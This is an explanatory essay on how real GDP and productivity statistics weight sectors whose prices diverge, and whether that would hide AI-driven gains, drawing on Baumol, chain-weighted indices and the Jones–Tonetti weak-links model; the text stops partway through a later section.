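# Does GDP growth reveal AI-driven productivity gains when sector prices diverge?

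## How real GDP growth is calculated when sector prices move apart

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, while real GDP is an index of the quantity of output, with price changes removed. Real GDP growth is the usual measure of how fast an economy is advancing, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use it to discuss how much AI has changed the economy and how much it will.

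Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, observes that economists and AI forecasters commonly treat real GDP, or a productivity figure based on it, as a measure of prosperity. He thinks they are wrong to. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 economic indicators on the reasoning that a transformation of growth and productivity should eventually show up in them. Its update of 1 July 2026 reported no decisive evidence of one. Some proposals attach consequences to such statistics through economic tripwires. A tripwire is an economic statistic and a threshold, fixed in advance, and crossing the threshold signals a transformation or triggers a policy. The transformation is usually the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect rivals that of the Industrial Revolution.

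Large productivity gains from AI might not show up as the fast GDP growth that such proposals assume, because AI is unlikely to lower all prices at the same pace. If software and legal drafting become almost free while nursing and housing do not, spending may shift towards nursing and housing, and the formula for real GDP would then give less and less weight to the cheap, fast-growing sectors. Economists who start from this arithmetic reach different conclusions. Some regard the resulting slow growth as an accurate measure of what the economy has gained. Others think that people could become much better off without GDP growth showing it, that official statistics miss a good part of what AI produces, or that automation would eventually reach the expensive sectors too and raise growth.

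### From spending to quantities

For most products, statisticians estimate the change in quantity by dividing what buyers spent by a price index for the product, called a deflator, rather than by counting physical units. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, gives an example. If buyers spent $14 on a product whose price index has risen from 100 to 112, the quantity is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 at the prices of the reference year. A better product at the same price should count as a price fall. Statisticians make this quality adjustment in several ways, often by estimating what buyers pay for each measured characteristic (a hedonic adjustment).

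Separating price changes from quantity changes is fairly simple for a single product. It is harder for a whole economy, which has no single rate of inflation because prices move relative to one another. BEA calls this the fundamental problem in adjusting GDP for inflation. Quantities of different products, such as apples and haircuts, can't be added directly, so statisticians have to weight them. The natural weights are expenditure shares, the fraction of total spending that goes to each product.

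Productivity statistics have the same problem because they are calculated from real output. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of real output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. If real GDP growth depends on the choice of weights, growth in both measures does too, and using TFP instead of GDP to gauge AI's effect does not avoid the problem.

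### Two sectors, three years

A two-sector example shows how the choice of weights can affect measured real GDP growth. Sector A sells something that AI makes rapidly cheaper, such as routine software. Sector H sells something that still takes as many human hours as before, such as nursing care. All output goes directly to final buyers and is measured in units of constant quality.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
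|---|---|---|---|
| A: units sold | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| A: price | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| A: spending | $100 | $80 | $64 |
| H: units sold | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| H: price | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.36 |
| H: spending | $100 | $120 | $136 |
| Nominal GDP | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| A's expenditure share | 50% | 40% | 32% |

Nominal GDP stands still, although the economy is plainly producing more. How much more?

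One approach is to value both years' output at the earlier year's prices. At year 1 prices, the output of year 2 is worth 400 × $1 plus 100 × $1, or $500, against $200 the year before. Growth is 150%. This is a Laspeyres quantity index. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later year, it is

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀

where Σ means adding up over all goods. The Paasche index uses the later year's prices instead:

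Paasche = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀

At year 2 prices, year 1's output would have cost $140 (100 × $0.20 plus 100 × $1.20). Year 2's output cost $200, so growth is 43%.

Both calculations are correct, but the Laspeyres index values all 300 extra units of A at a dollar each, although buyers took them only once the price had dropped to 20 cents. It therefore overstates what the extra output was worth to them. The Paasche index values the original 100 units at 20 cents each, although buyers had been willing to pay a dollar for every one, so it understates how much the extra output added. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (the international standard for these statistics), notes that the Laspeyres figure will be higher whenever quantities rise most where prices fall, as expected when buyers respond to prices. It also finds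 no reason to prefer either year's weights if the aim is simply to compare the two years.

The usual compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Fisher index here is √(2.50 × 1.43), or 1.89, so real GDP grows by 89%. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes differ this much because relative prices moved so far in a single year. The gap is smaller in BEA's teaching example, where apple output rises from 10 to 20 and orange output falls from 30 to 20, while the price of apples rises from $0.20 to $0.25 and that of oranges from $0.10 to $0.20. Growth is 20% by the Laspeyres index, 5.9% by the Paasche index and 12.7% by the Fisher index. All three would have been equal if both prices had changed in the same proportion.

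In the following year, output rises from $200 to $440, or 120%, at year 2 prices, and from $152 to $200, or 32%, at year 3 prices. The Fisher index gives growth of 70%, down from 89% the year before. Sector A quadrupled its output in both years and sector H produced the same 100 units throughout, so measured growth fell only because A's growth received less weight.

The choice of prices matters even more over the full two years. Output rises 8.5-fold at year 1 prices but 1.43-fold at year 3 prices. Multiplying the two annual Fisher figures (1.89 × 1.70) gives a 3.2-fold rise. Official US growth rates use this last method, called a chain-weighted index, which updates the price weights every period and multiplies the period-to-period growth rates together.

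General inflation does not affect the real growth figures, because they depend only on quantities and relative prices. If every price in year 3 were ten times higher, nominal GDP would be $2,000, but the real growth figures would not change.

### The share-weighted growth formula

There is a simpler way to see why growth fell. Imagine that prices and quantities change smoothly and that statisticians observe them at every instant. Real growth is then

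g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i and sᵢ is its expenditure share at that moment. Economists call an index built up in this way a Divisia index. It follows from splitting nominal growth in two. Total spending is the sum of price times quantity over all goods, so its growth rate is the share-weighted sum of price changes plus the share-weighted sum of quantity changes. The price part is inflation and the quantity part is real growth. In the two-sector economy, where total spending never changes, the two parts cancel. By the Fisher formula the price level falls 47% in the first year and 41% in the second, which is what turns a flat $200 into rapid real growth.

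Because H's quantity never changes, real GDP growth equals A's share times A's growth rate, so growth slows as A's share falls. In year 1, when A's share is 50%, an extra 1% of A adds 0.5% to real GDP. By year 3, A's share is down to 32%, and the same extra 1% adds 0.32%. A sector whose share halves must grow twice as fast to keep its contribution steady.

Statistical agencies have annual or quarterly data, so they need some average of the weights at the start and end of each period. The Törnqvist index, the most direct discrete version of the formula, weights each good's log growth by the average of its expenditure shares in the two periods. This gives 0.45 × ln 4 = 0.62, or 87% growth, for the first year and 0.36 × ln 4 = 0.50, or 65%, for the second, compared with 89% and 70% under the Fisher index. In ordinary economies, where quantities do not quadruple in a year, the two indices are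 almost identical, so Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, can treat official real growth as approximately an average of component growth rates weighted by nominal spending.

### Why agencies gave up fixed prices

Until 1996, BEA valued output in every year at the prices of one base year. This made real GDP easy to explain, and its components added up to total GDP, but the growth rate depended on the choice of base year. Whelan, then at the Federal Reserve Board, recalculated US growth in 1998 using different base years. The economy grew 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

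The distortion came mostly from computers, whose quality-adjusted price had collapsed. Goods that become relatively cheap tend to be the goods whose quantities grow fastest, so a base year from before the price fall gives the fastest growers too much weight, an error economists call substitution bias. BEA notes that fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate growth before it. Measured in 1970 prices, US growth in 1998 would have exceeded a warning threshold of, say, 30% a year, even though it was about 4% by the modern method.

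BEA had tried to contain the problem by moving the base year forward about every five years. This improved the recent figures but made the older ones worse, and past growth rates had to be revised each time. More fundamentally, Whelan questioned why anyone should care what output would have been worth if all prices had stayed at their level in a particular year. The extra computers bought in 1998 would have been enormously valuable at 1992 prices, but people would not have bought so many at those prices. Similarly, sector A's 1,600 units are worth $1,600 at the first year's price, even though the economy's entire annual spending is $200.

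*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Charles Jones, 2002) illustrates the flaw in measuring growth at fixed prices with an economy that produces only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10% a year and orange output does not grow. With fixed prices, measured growth starts at about 5% and rises towards 10%, because computers come to dominate the total even though consumers still spend half their income on oranges. The chain-weighted index gives 5% growth every year. The fixed-price measure accelerates although the economy's pattern of growth does not change, which makes it a poor guide to whether an economy's growth has accelerated.

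That argument for chaining seems to me hard to resist as far as growth rates go, and statisticians broadly accept it.

The United Nations chapter recommends annual chaining. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual on quarterly accounts calls annual chain indices superior to fixed-base ones because their weights reflect current conditions.

Chaining still requires a choice of formula for each link, and the case for Fisher's rests partly on two consistency tests. First, if the two-sector economy moved from year 1 to year 2 and then back to its year 1 prices and quantities, the Fisher index would return to its starting value. A chained Laspeyres index would show growth of 150% followed by a fall of 30%, leaving real GDP 75% higher even though output was back where it started. Second, the Fisher quantity index multiplied by the Fisher price index exactly equals the change in nominal spending.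 Not every country uses the Fisher formula. It needs current-period weights, which arrive late, and the IMF manual describes a system of Laspeyres volume indices as an acceptable alternative.

One drawback of chaining is that the real outputs of the sectors no longer add up to real GDP. In year 1 dollars, sector A's output in year 3 is $1,600 and sector H's is $100, while chained real GDP is $643. Dividing A's real output by real GDP would make A 249% of the economy, when its actual share of spending is 32%. BEA therefore tells users to calculate shares from current-dollar figures, and the same method should be used to measure how large "the AI sector" has become. Subtraction fails for the same reason. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP gives growth of 2.1% a year for the rest of the US economy in 1996–98, when the correct figure was 3.2%.

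A deeper problem with chaining is path dependence. A chained index can give different total growth for the same start and end points, depending on prices and quantities in the years between. Comparing year 1 directly with year 3 using a Fisher index gives 3.5-fold growth, whereas chaining through year 2 gave 3.2-fold. The United Nations chapter warns that chaining performs worse than a direct comparison when prices and quantities swing one way and then back. It recommends chaining anyway, because the forces behind long-run changes in relative prices, such as technological progress, do not often reverse.

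Some of this discrepancy comes from having only annual data, but some can remain even with perfect data, depending on people's preferences. Preferences are homothetic when a richer person buys the same mix of goods as a poorer one, only more of each. If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, the continuous index depends only on where the economy starts and ends, and it tracks how well off people are. Real people do not have such preferences, and much of the dispute over GDP and AI is about how much this matters.

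### Baumol's argument

So far the example has simply assumed that A's share falls. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) gives the classic explanation of why it might fall and what would follow. Baumol divided economic activities into two kinds. In progressive activities, output per hour rises steadily, because labour is only a means to the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it. In the other kind, productivity rises only sporadically, because the labour more or less is the product. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and dropping a player to raise productivity would make the performance worse.

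Baumol's model has labour as the only input. Output per hour is constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a constant rate r in the progressive sector. Workers can move between sectors, so wages rise together. If wages keep pace with productivity in the progressive sector, its cost per unit stays constant. The stagnant sector pays the same rising wages for the same hourly output, so its cost per unit rises at rate r without limit. A nurse or a musician costs more because an hour of work in the progressive sector now produces more.

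What happens next depends on demand, and Baumol considered two cases. In one, buyers respond to the price change just enough to keep their relative outlays on the two goods constant. Each sector then keeps its share of the labour force, and the output of the stagnant sector shrinks towards nothing relative to the other's. In the second case, society insists on consuming the two goods in a fixed ratio, perhaps with the help of subsidies. Labour then has to move into the stagnant sector, year after year, until almost everyone works there. Baumol derived the growth rate of total output in this case as

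r ÷ (1 + Keʳᵗ)

where t is time and K is the initial ratio of stagnant-sector to progressive-sector labour. With workers evenly divided at the start and r at 10%, growth begins at 5% a year. Thirty years later it is below 0.5%, though productivity in the progressive sector is still rising at 10%.

In Baumol's fixed-ratio case, growth really does slow, whichever index is used. Both outputs grow at the same rate, so every set of weights gives the same growth rate, including weights based on the fixed prices that BEA abandoned. The choice of index does matter in the range between Baumol's two cases, which includes the two-sector example. The term "Baumol effect" now covers the whole pattern, in which spending and labour shift towards sectors with slow productivity growth and this shift lowers aggregate growth.

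### What decides whether the cheap sector loses share

Baumol's cases differ in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good or task with another when relative prices change. If A becomes 1% cheaper relative to H, buyers raise their purchases of A relative to H by about σ%, so spending on A relative to H changes by about (σ − 1)%. When σ is below 1, the extra purchases do not make up for the lower price, and A's share of spending falls. The share stays constant when σ equals 1 and rises when σ is above 1.

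Baumol's fixed ratio corresponds to the extreme case of σ = 0, while his constant outlays and Jones's computers and oranges correspond to σ = 1. In the two-sector example, A's relative price falls six-fold in the first year while its relative quantity rises four-fold, so σ is about 0.8 if income has no separate effect on what people buy. The next table shows why these differences in σ matter. It starts with equal spending on A and H, then holds H's output fixed while A's output quadruples every year.

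| σ | A's share after five years | Fisher growth, first year | Fisher growth, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 71% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 90% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 124% | 274% |

The four economies differ little in the first year. By the fifth, one has almost stopped growing and another is nearly quadrupling its real GDP every year, even though technical progress is identical in all four. A σ just below 1 also delays the Baumol effect. With σ at 0.8, growth does not drop below 4% until the twelfth year, when A produces nearly 17 million times its original output. Someone who predicts modest GDP growth because "spending will shift to the slow sectors" therefore needs evidence both for the value of σ and for how large the gap in productivity growth will be.

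Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, generalised the model to any number of sectors and included capital as well as labour. Outside the capital-goods sector, employment in one sector relative to another grows at (1 − σ) times the gap between their rates of TFP growth, and labour moves towards the slower sector only if σ is below 1. They find that this fits the historical record. Across countries and over time, services' share of spending has changed far more than their share of real consumption, as would be expected if buyers keep purchasing much the same things after relative prices change.

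Ngai and Pissarides disagree with Baumol's conclusion that growth tends to zero. He left out capital for ease of exposition. In their model, which includes it, aggregate growth can continue at a steady rate while labour moves into the stagnant sector. Part of the disagreement is about units, since they measure aggregate output in terms of manufactured goods, whose price is falling relative to that of services, and not with a share-weighted index. But growth stays above zero with a share-weighted index too, because progress in manufacturing makes machines cheaper and the stagnant sector also uses machines. If capital earns a third of income and TFP in manufacturing grows 2% a year, capital per worker in their model grows 3% a year, and output per worker rises 1% a year even in a sector with no technical progress of its own. Share-weighted consumption growth per person then settles at 1% a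 year, and would be higher if progress in making capital goods were faster.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this argument to AI. It models the economy's output as a combination of many tasks with σ below 1, so the tasks people still perform are weak links, meaning essential tasks that limit total output however abundant the others become. As capital accumulates, automated goods get cheaper and their share of GDP falls, just as sector A's did. But in the model AI also takes over tasks that previously needed people, and spending on each newly automated task adds to the automated share. A σ below 1 is therefore not enough to determine whether that share rises or falls. The direction depends on whether automation spreads to new tasks faster than it makes the old ones cheaper, and Aghion and colleagues say economists do not yet know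 enough about the process to assume an answer.

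## The case that slow GDP growth would be an accurate report

On one view, a good measure of growth should give less and less weight to a product that AI makes abundant. If AI supplied unlimited legal drafting while the number of nurses and houses barely changed, people would soon have all the drafting they could use. The total gain would be small, so slow GDP growth would be accurate.

Charles Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, holds this view even though he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects weak links to delay most of the gain. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk in May 2026,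 Jones calculated that because software is 2% of GDP, infinite software would make us "just 2% richer".

Jones also points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

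The case depends on two claims, one about production and one about measurement. The production claim is that abundance in some tasks adds little to total output while other essential tasks stay scarce. The measurement claim is that real GDP growth measures what the added output is worth to people. Jones argues for the production claim but assumes the measurement claim when he infers from a 2% rise in GDP that people are 2% richer. Economists can prove the measurement claim under certain conditions.

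### When GDP growth equals the gain to buyers

Suppose that everyone has the same homothetic preferences. A utility index u with constant returns can then represent how well off people are. Constant returns means that multiplying every quantity by some number k multiplies the index by k:

u(kq₁, …, kqₙ) = k × u(q₁, …, qₙ)

A 3% rise in this index has a concrete meaning: people are as well off as if they had 3% more of every good.

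Let uᵢ be the marginal utility of good i, the amount that one more unit adds to u. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to k, and then setting k to 1, gives

Σ uᵢqᵢ = u

This is Euler's theorem. It splits the whole of u into one piece for each good.

Now let the quantities change slightly, each at its own growth rate gᵢ. The index changes by the sum of uᵢqᵢgᵢ over all goods, so its growth rate is

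growth of u = Σ (uᵢqᵢ ÷ u) gᵢ

Prices supply the last step. If a dollar spent on apples brought more extra utility than a dollar spent on haircuts, buyers would move money to apples until the difference disappeared. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities, so uᵢ = λpᵢ for some number λ that is the same for every good. Putting this into the weight on good i, and replacing u by Euler's sum, gives

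uᵢqᵢ ÷ u = λpᵢqᵢ ÷ Σ λpⱼqⱼ = pᵢqᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼqⱼ = sᵢ

The λs cancel and what remains is the good's expenditure share. So the growth of u equals Σ sᵢgᵢ, the formula for real growth.

On these assumptions, the shrinking weight on a cheap good reflects how much buyers value having more of it. A good that takes 2% of spending gets a weight of 2% because 1% more of it is worth as much to buyers as 0.02% more of every good.

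The proof makes demanding assumptions. It requires that preferences are homothetic, which real people's are not, that tastes do not change, and that quality is measured correctly. It also covers only consumption, whereas GDP includes investment, which benefits people only later. But it shows that explosive growth in one sector is not enough reason to doubt a low GDP growth figure.

The same algebra works for the tasks that firms perform as well as the goods that people buy. If a constant-returns production function replaces u and each task is paid its marginal product, growth in total output is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares.

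### What an infinite supply of one task is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build the production claim into a formula for output. Total output Y combines the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ between them. When σ is below 1, one can write their formula as

1 ÷ Yᵐ = Σ (αᵢ ÷ Yᵢᵐ), where m = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

and αᵢ is a fixed number for the importance of task i. With σ at 0.5, m is 1 and Y is a kind of average that the smallest numbers dominate. For example, take two equally important tasks that both start with an output of 1. If the output of one rises to 10, total output rises to 1.82. If it rises to a million, total output stays just below 2.

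To find the limit in general, multiply the formula through by Yᵐ. The terms on the right then add up to 1, and each is the cost share of its task, as long as each task earns its marginal product. Now let the output of a task with cost share s grow without limit while every other output stays the same. Its term falls to zero. Since that term made up a fraction s of 1 ÷ Yᵐ, the new level of output Y′ satisfies

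1 ÷ Y′ᵐ = (1 − s) ÷ Yᵐ

and therefore

Y′ ÷ Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When the share s is small, the proportional gain in GDP is roughly s × σ ÷ (1 − σ). Jones's rule that infinite software raises GDP by software's share of GDP is the special case where σ is 0.5. The next table shows how many times larger GDP becomes for other values of σ.

| σ | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite output of tasks worth one third of GDP | Infinite output of tasks worth half of GDP |
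|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |

At σ = 0.9, infinite software raises GDP by 20%, ten times as much as in Jones's example. At σ = 1 or above, the gain has no limit because no task is essential.

The column for one third of GDP matches Jones and Tonetti's example of automating all cognitive work, which they take to account for half of labour income. At their preferred σ of 0.3, they put the gain at 18%, though ordinary rounding would make it 19%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives a similar example in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure for this example if σ is 0.2.

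These gains assume that the output of every other task stays the same. That makes little difference for software, but it matters a good deal for cognitive work because it leaves a large part of the workforce idle. If AI did half of all labour's tasks, the workers it replaced could move to the other half. Suppose they are equally good at those tasks, so that the remaining human tasks get twice as much labour, and the output of tasks that machines already perform stays the same. At σ = 0.3 the gain is then 48% instead of 19%, which is still far from an explosion.

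Real GDP would record exactly the gain in the formula if its weights were updated continuously, but annual weights could make it overstate the gain. In the earlier example, an economy starts with equal spending on two goods, σ is 0.5, and the output of one good quadruples every year. True output can never more than double, but an annually chained Fisher index would show it rising about 2.5-fold in total, because prices would change too much between updates of the weights.

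### Near-complete automation with ordinary growth

Infinite output of a fixed set of tasks is an artificial case, because AI also takes over new tasks. Aghion and colleagues suppose that each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

In the model, growth settles at a constant rate, rather than rising, as machines replace people in production. Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. Total output rises because these tasks are the weak links. Automation thus has the same effect as making every worker more productive. It also spreads the capital stock over more tasks, which saving and investment must offset. Long-run growth is θ ÷ (1 − σ) a year. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year (θ = 0.01), output grows at 2%, about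 the historical US rate.

In the simulation, capital's share of income rises from zero towards about one third. Labour continues to earn about two thirds, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. An observer would see AI replace people in one occupation after another, while GDP grew at about the same rate as before. Within the model, that growth rate would be accurate, because it is how fast total output is rising.

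Aghion and colleagues chose this path of automation to show what was possible, while Jones and Tonetti try to find out how fast automation has actually happened.

### How much past growth depended on automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm does each task with machines or with people, whichever is cheaper, and it automates the task when the two costs become equal. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. TFP growth then has two parts:

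TFP growth = b + capital's share of income × d

Here d is the gap between the rates at which machines and people improve at their tasks. The term b covers people's improvement and everything that raises productivity in all tasks alike.

Jones and Tonetti take output, TFP and income shares from official US accounts. Their data cover the whole private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and publishing (which includes software) from 1987 to 2017.

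To separate b from d, Jones and Tonetti must also assume that the tasks being automated at any time use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which says that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. When every task is essential, people have to spend the most time on the tasks they are worst at, and machines would take over those tasks first. This is plausible for arithmetic or threshing grain, but they leave it to future research to test whether it holds in general.

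They also need to know what fraction of tasks the economy has automated, which no statistical agency records. To estimate it, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it how far the sector had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and took a simple average. For private business, their estimate of the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

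From this, Jones and Tonetti calculate that in private business machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that b was at most −0.1% a year. Practically all of the sector's TFP growth, which averaged 1.2% a year, therefore came from machines getting better at the tasks they had taken over.

They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the historical rate on tasks already automated, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. As machine work became cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero rather than reaching 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. This is the infinite-software calculation applied to history. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in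 both retail and software, and 20% in computers.

The 87% is a model result, not an observation, and it is sensitive to the inputs. With σ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They have not yet repeated the queries to see how much the answers vary.

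The figures have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more and found that a freeze would have removed essentially all TFP growth. They warned that the use of ChatGPT was the key weak link in their results. The January figures are close to those the March version reports for σ = 0.5, so a lower σ probably explains much of the change. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, since Jones and Tonetti calculate that switching from people to machines contributes nothing in itself.

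### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on producing ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks. Better machines lead to more automation, which raises output and so funds more research, a feedback loop they call a flywheel.

They run two simulations of the model, both starting in 2020. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. In the second, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" in Jones's slides, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people was 9.5 points a year. The next table shows how the results have changed during 2026.

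| | January version | March version | Jones's May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| History continues: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| History continues: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Machines improve as in computers: growth in 2040 | not included | 9.6% | 13% |

In the March version, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if past trends continue. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task, all but 3% of tasks, or a share that approaches 100% without reaching it. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but if people always have to do 3% of them, it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

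The fast simulation gives much less support to the expectation of modest growth. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The paper's subtitle is *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, but growth of 10% a year would still be obvious in the GDP statistics.

Growth eventually speeds up even in the slow simulation. In the March version's middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth approaches 19% a year, but this takes far more than a century. In the January version, the feedback was strong enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Fairly small changes in the inputs therefore greatly change predicted growth in the distant future but barely affect it over the next few decades, the period that matters for interpreting GDP figures now.

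The simulations cannot test the measurement claim. Output in the model is a constant-returns index of tasks, so share-weighted growth equals the true gain by construction. The simulations do estimate how large that gain might be.

### How well anyone knows σ

Jones and Tonetti infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues favour 0.3 in their survey of the literature, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because, when wages rise, firms can automate tasks as well as shift spending between them, and the estimates include both responses. They also cite computers, whose share of national income has fallen since 2000 although computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

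This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but much weaker evidence that it is 0.3. At 0.7, the top of the range, infinite software adds less than 5% to GDP, but infinite cognitive work adds about 158%, compared with 19% at 0.3. The argument is therefore strong for a narrow product such as software but weak for AI that can do most office work. The studies also describe how firms responded to ordinary changes in wages and prices, while the formula assumes that σ stays the same all the way to infinite supply, which nobody has observed.

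Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) reports that the paper by then used a σ of 0.2 and that its fast simulation showed 13% growth in 2040. A lower σ should slow growth, so other parts of the calibration presumably changed too.

### New tasks and faster automation

The model has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that nobody repaired computers or typed data into spreadsheets in the distant past, but they treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks, as when a tractor with satellite guidance replaces the ox and plough. They do this partly because, if every task is essential, adding one to the list can reduce output, which would be an odd effect for an invention to have. They also tried a version in which new products add variety, and say it complicates the model while giving many of the same predictions.

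The fixed list also affects the measurement, because ChatGPT had to choose tasks that already existed in 1950 and so left out all the work that has appeared since. People may do more of that newer work than of the older kind, so the 81% figure, which is the automated share of a mid-century list of tasks, may overstate how much of today's work machines do. The calculation of what infinite software is worth likewise covers only the uses that software has now. If nearly free software made possible products that nobody can buy today, the gain could be larger than software's present 2% share suggests.

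Bayesian Investor objects instead to how slowly Jones and Tonetti expect automation to proceed. They name some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In this view, σ hardly matters once the scarce inputs are things like energy rather than human labour. The blogger disputes the model's assumed speed of automation, not the model itself, and thinks it would produce similar forecasts if automation were faster. The case for robots by 2030 rests mainly on extending the trend in AI's performance on cognitive work to physical work, so it is more a forecast than a refutation. But the blogger is right that Jones and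 Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not show a recent break in the trend.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 11 March 2026) raises more fundamental doubts about the January version. Coey accepts the model as an account of past automation but sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. In the model, research produces a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones notes in the slides that weak links earn high returns, which supports this objection. Because it has only one stock of ideas, the model also cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular. Finally, the model assumes that AI would leave the research process unchanged. Coey doubts this, because AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

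Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that companies can build up through investment. This would make a difference only if digital workers could do tasks that the model's machines cannot yet do, because the model already lets capital replace people completely in any task it can perform. Coey's remaining point seems stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. Many people now use AI to help with their work, and if it speeds up the bottleneck tasks without taking them over, these weak links improve sooner.

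Jones and Tonetti seem not to have answered Coey directly. The March version of their paper, dated 18 days after Coey's essay, introduced the fast simulation, which meets the objection that the future may not resemble the average of the past. The model still has one stock of ideas and no joint work by people and machines. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" but doesn't offer one.

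If Coey or Bayesian Investor is right, the bottlenecks will ease sooner and GDP growth will rise. Both disagree with Jones about how large the gains from AI will be, but neither disputes that GDP would reflect them.

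## The case that GDP growth can slow while people become much better off

Other writers accept that growth could be slow for the reasons Baumol gave, but deny that the gains would therefore be small. Some of their arguments require non-homothetic preferences, and others apply only to an index with fixed prices. The strongest comes from Trammell, who argues that GDP growth can mislead even if statisticians measure every price and quantity perfectly.

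### Zero growth after great abundance

Coey, who criticized Jones and Tonetti's model, argued in 2025 that people draw the wrong lesson from the Baumol effect. Growth may fall to zero because AI has made one sector's output so abundant that hardly anyone needs to spend money on it. Such an economy would differ greatly from today's stagnant economies, and its people might be far richer than before.

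Coey illustrates this with an economy in which labour produces houses and code. Output per builder is constant, while output per programmer grows at a steady rate g. People want houses and code in equal amounts, and extra units of one without the other are useless. This is Baumol's fixed-ratio case again, with σ = 0. Half the workforce starts in each sector, but nearly everyone ends up building houses, and growth falls towards zero.

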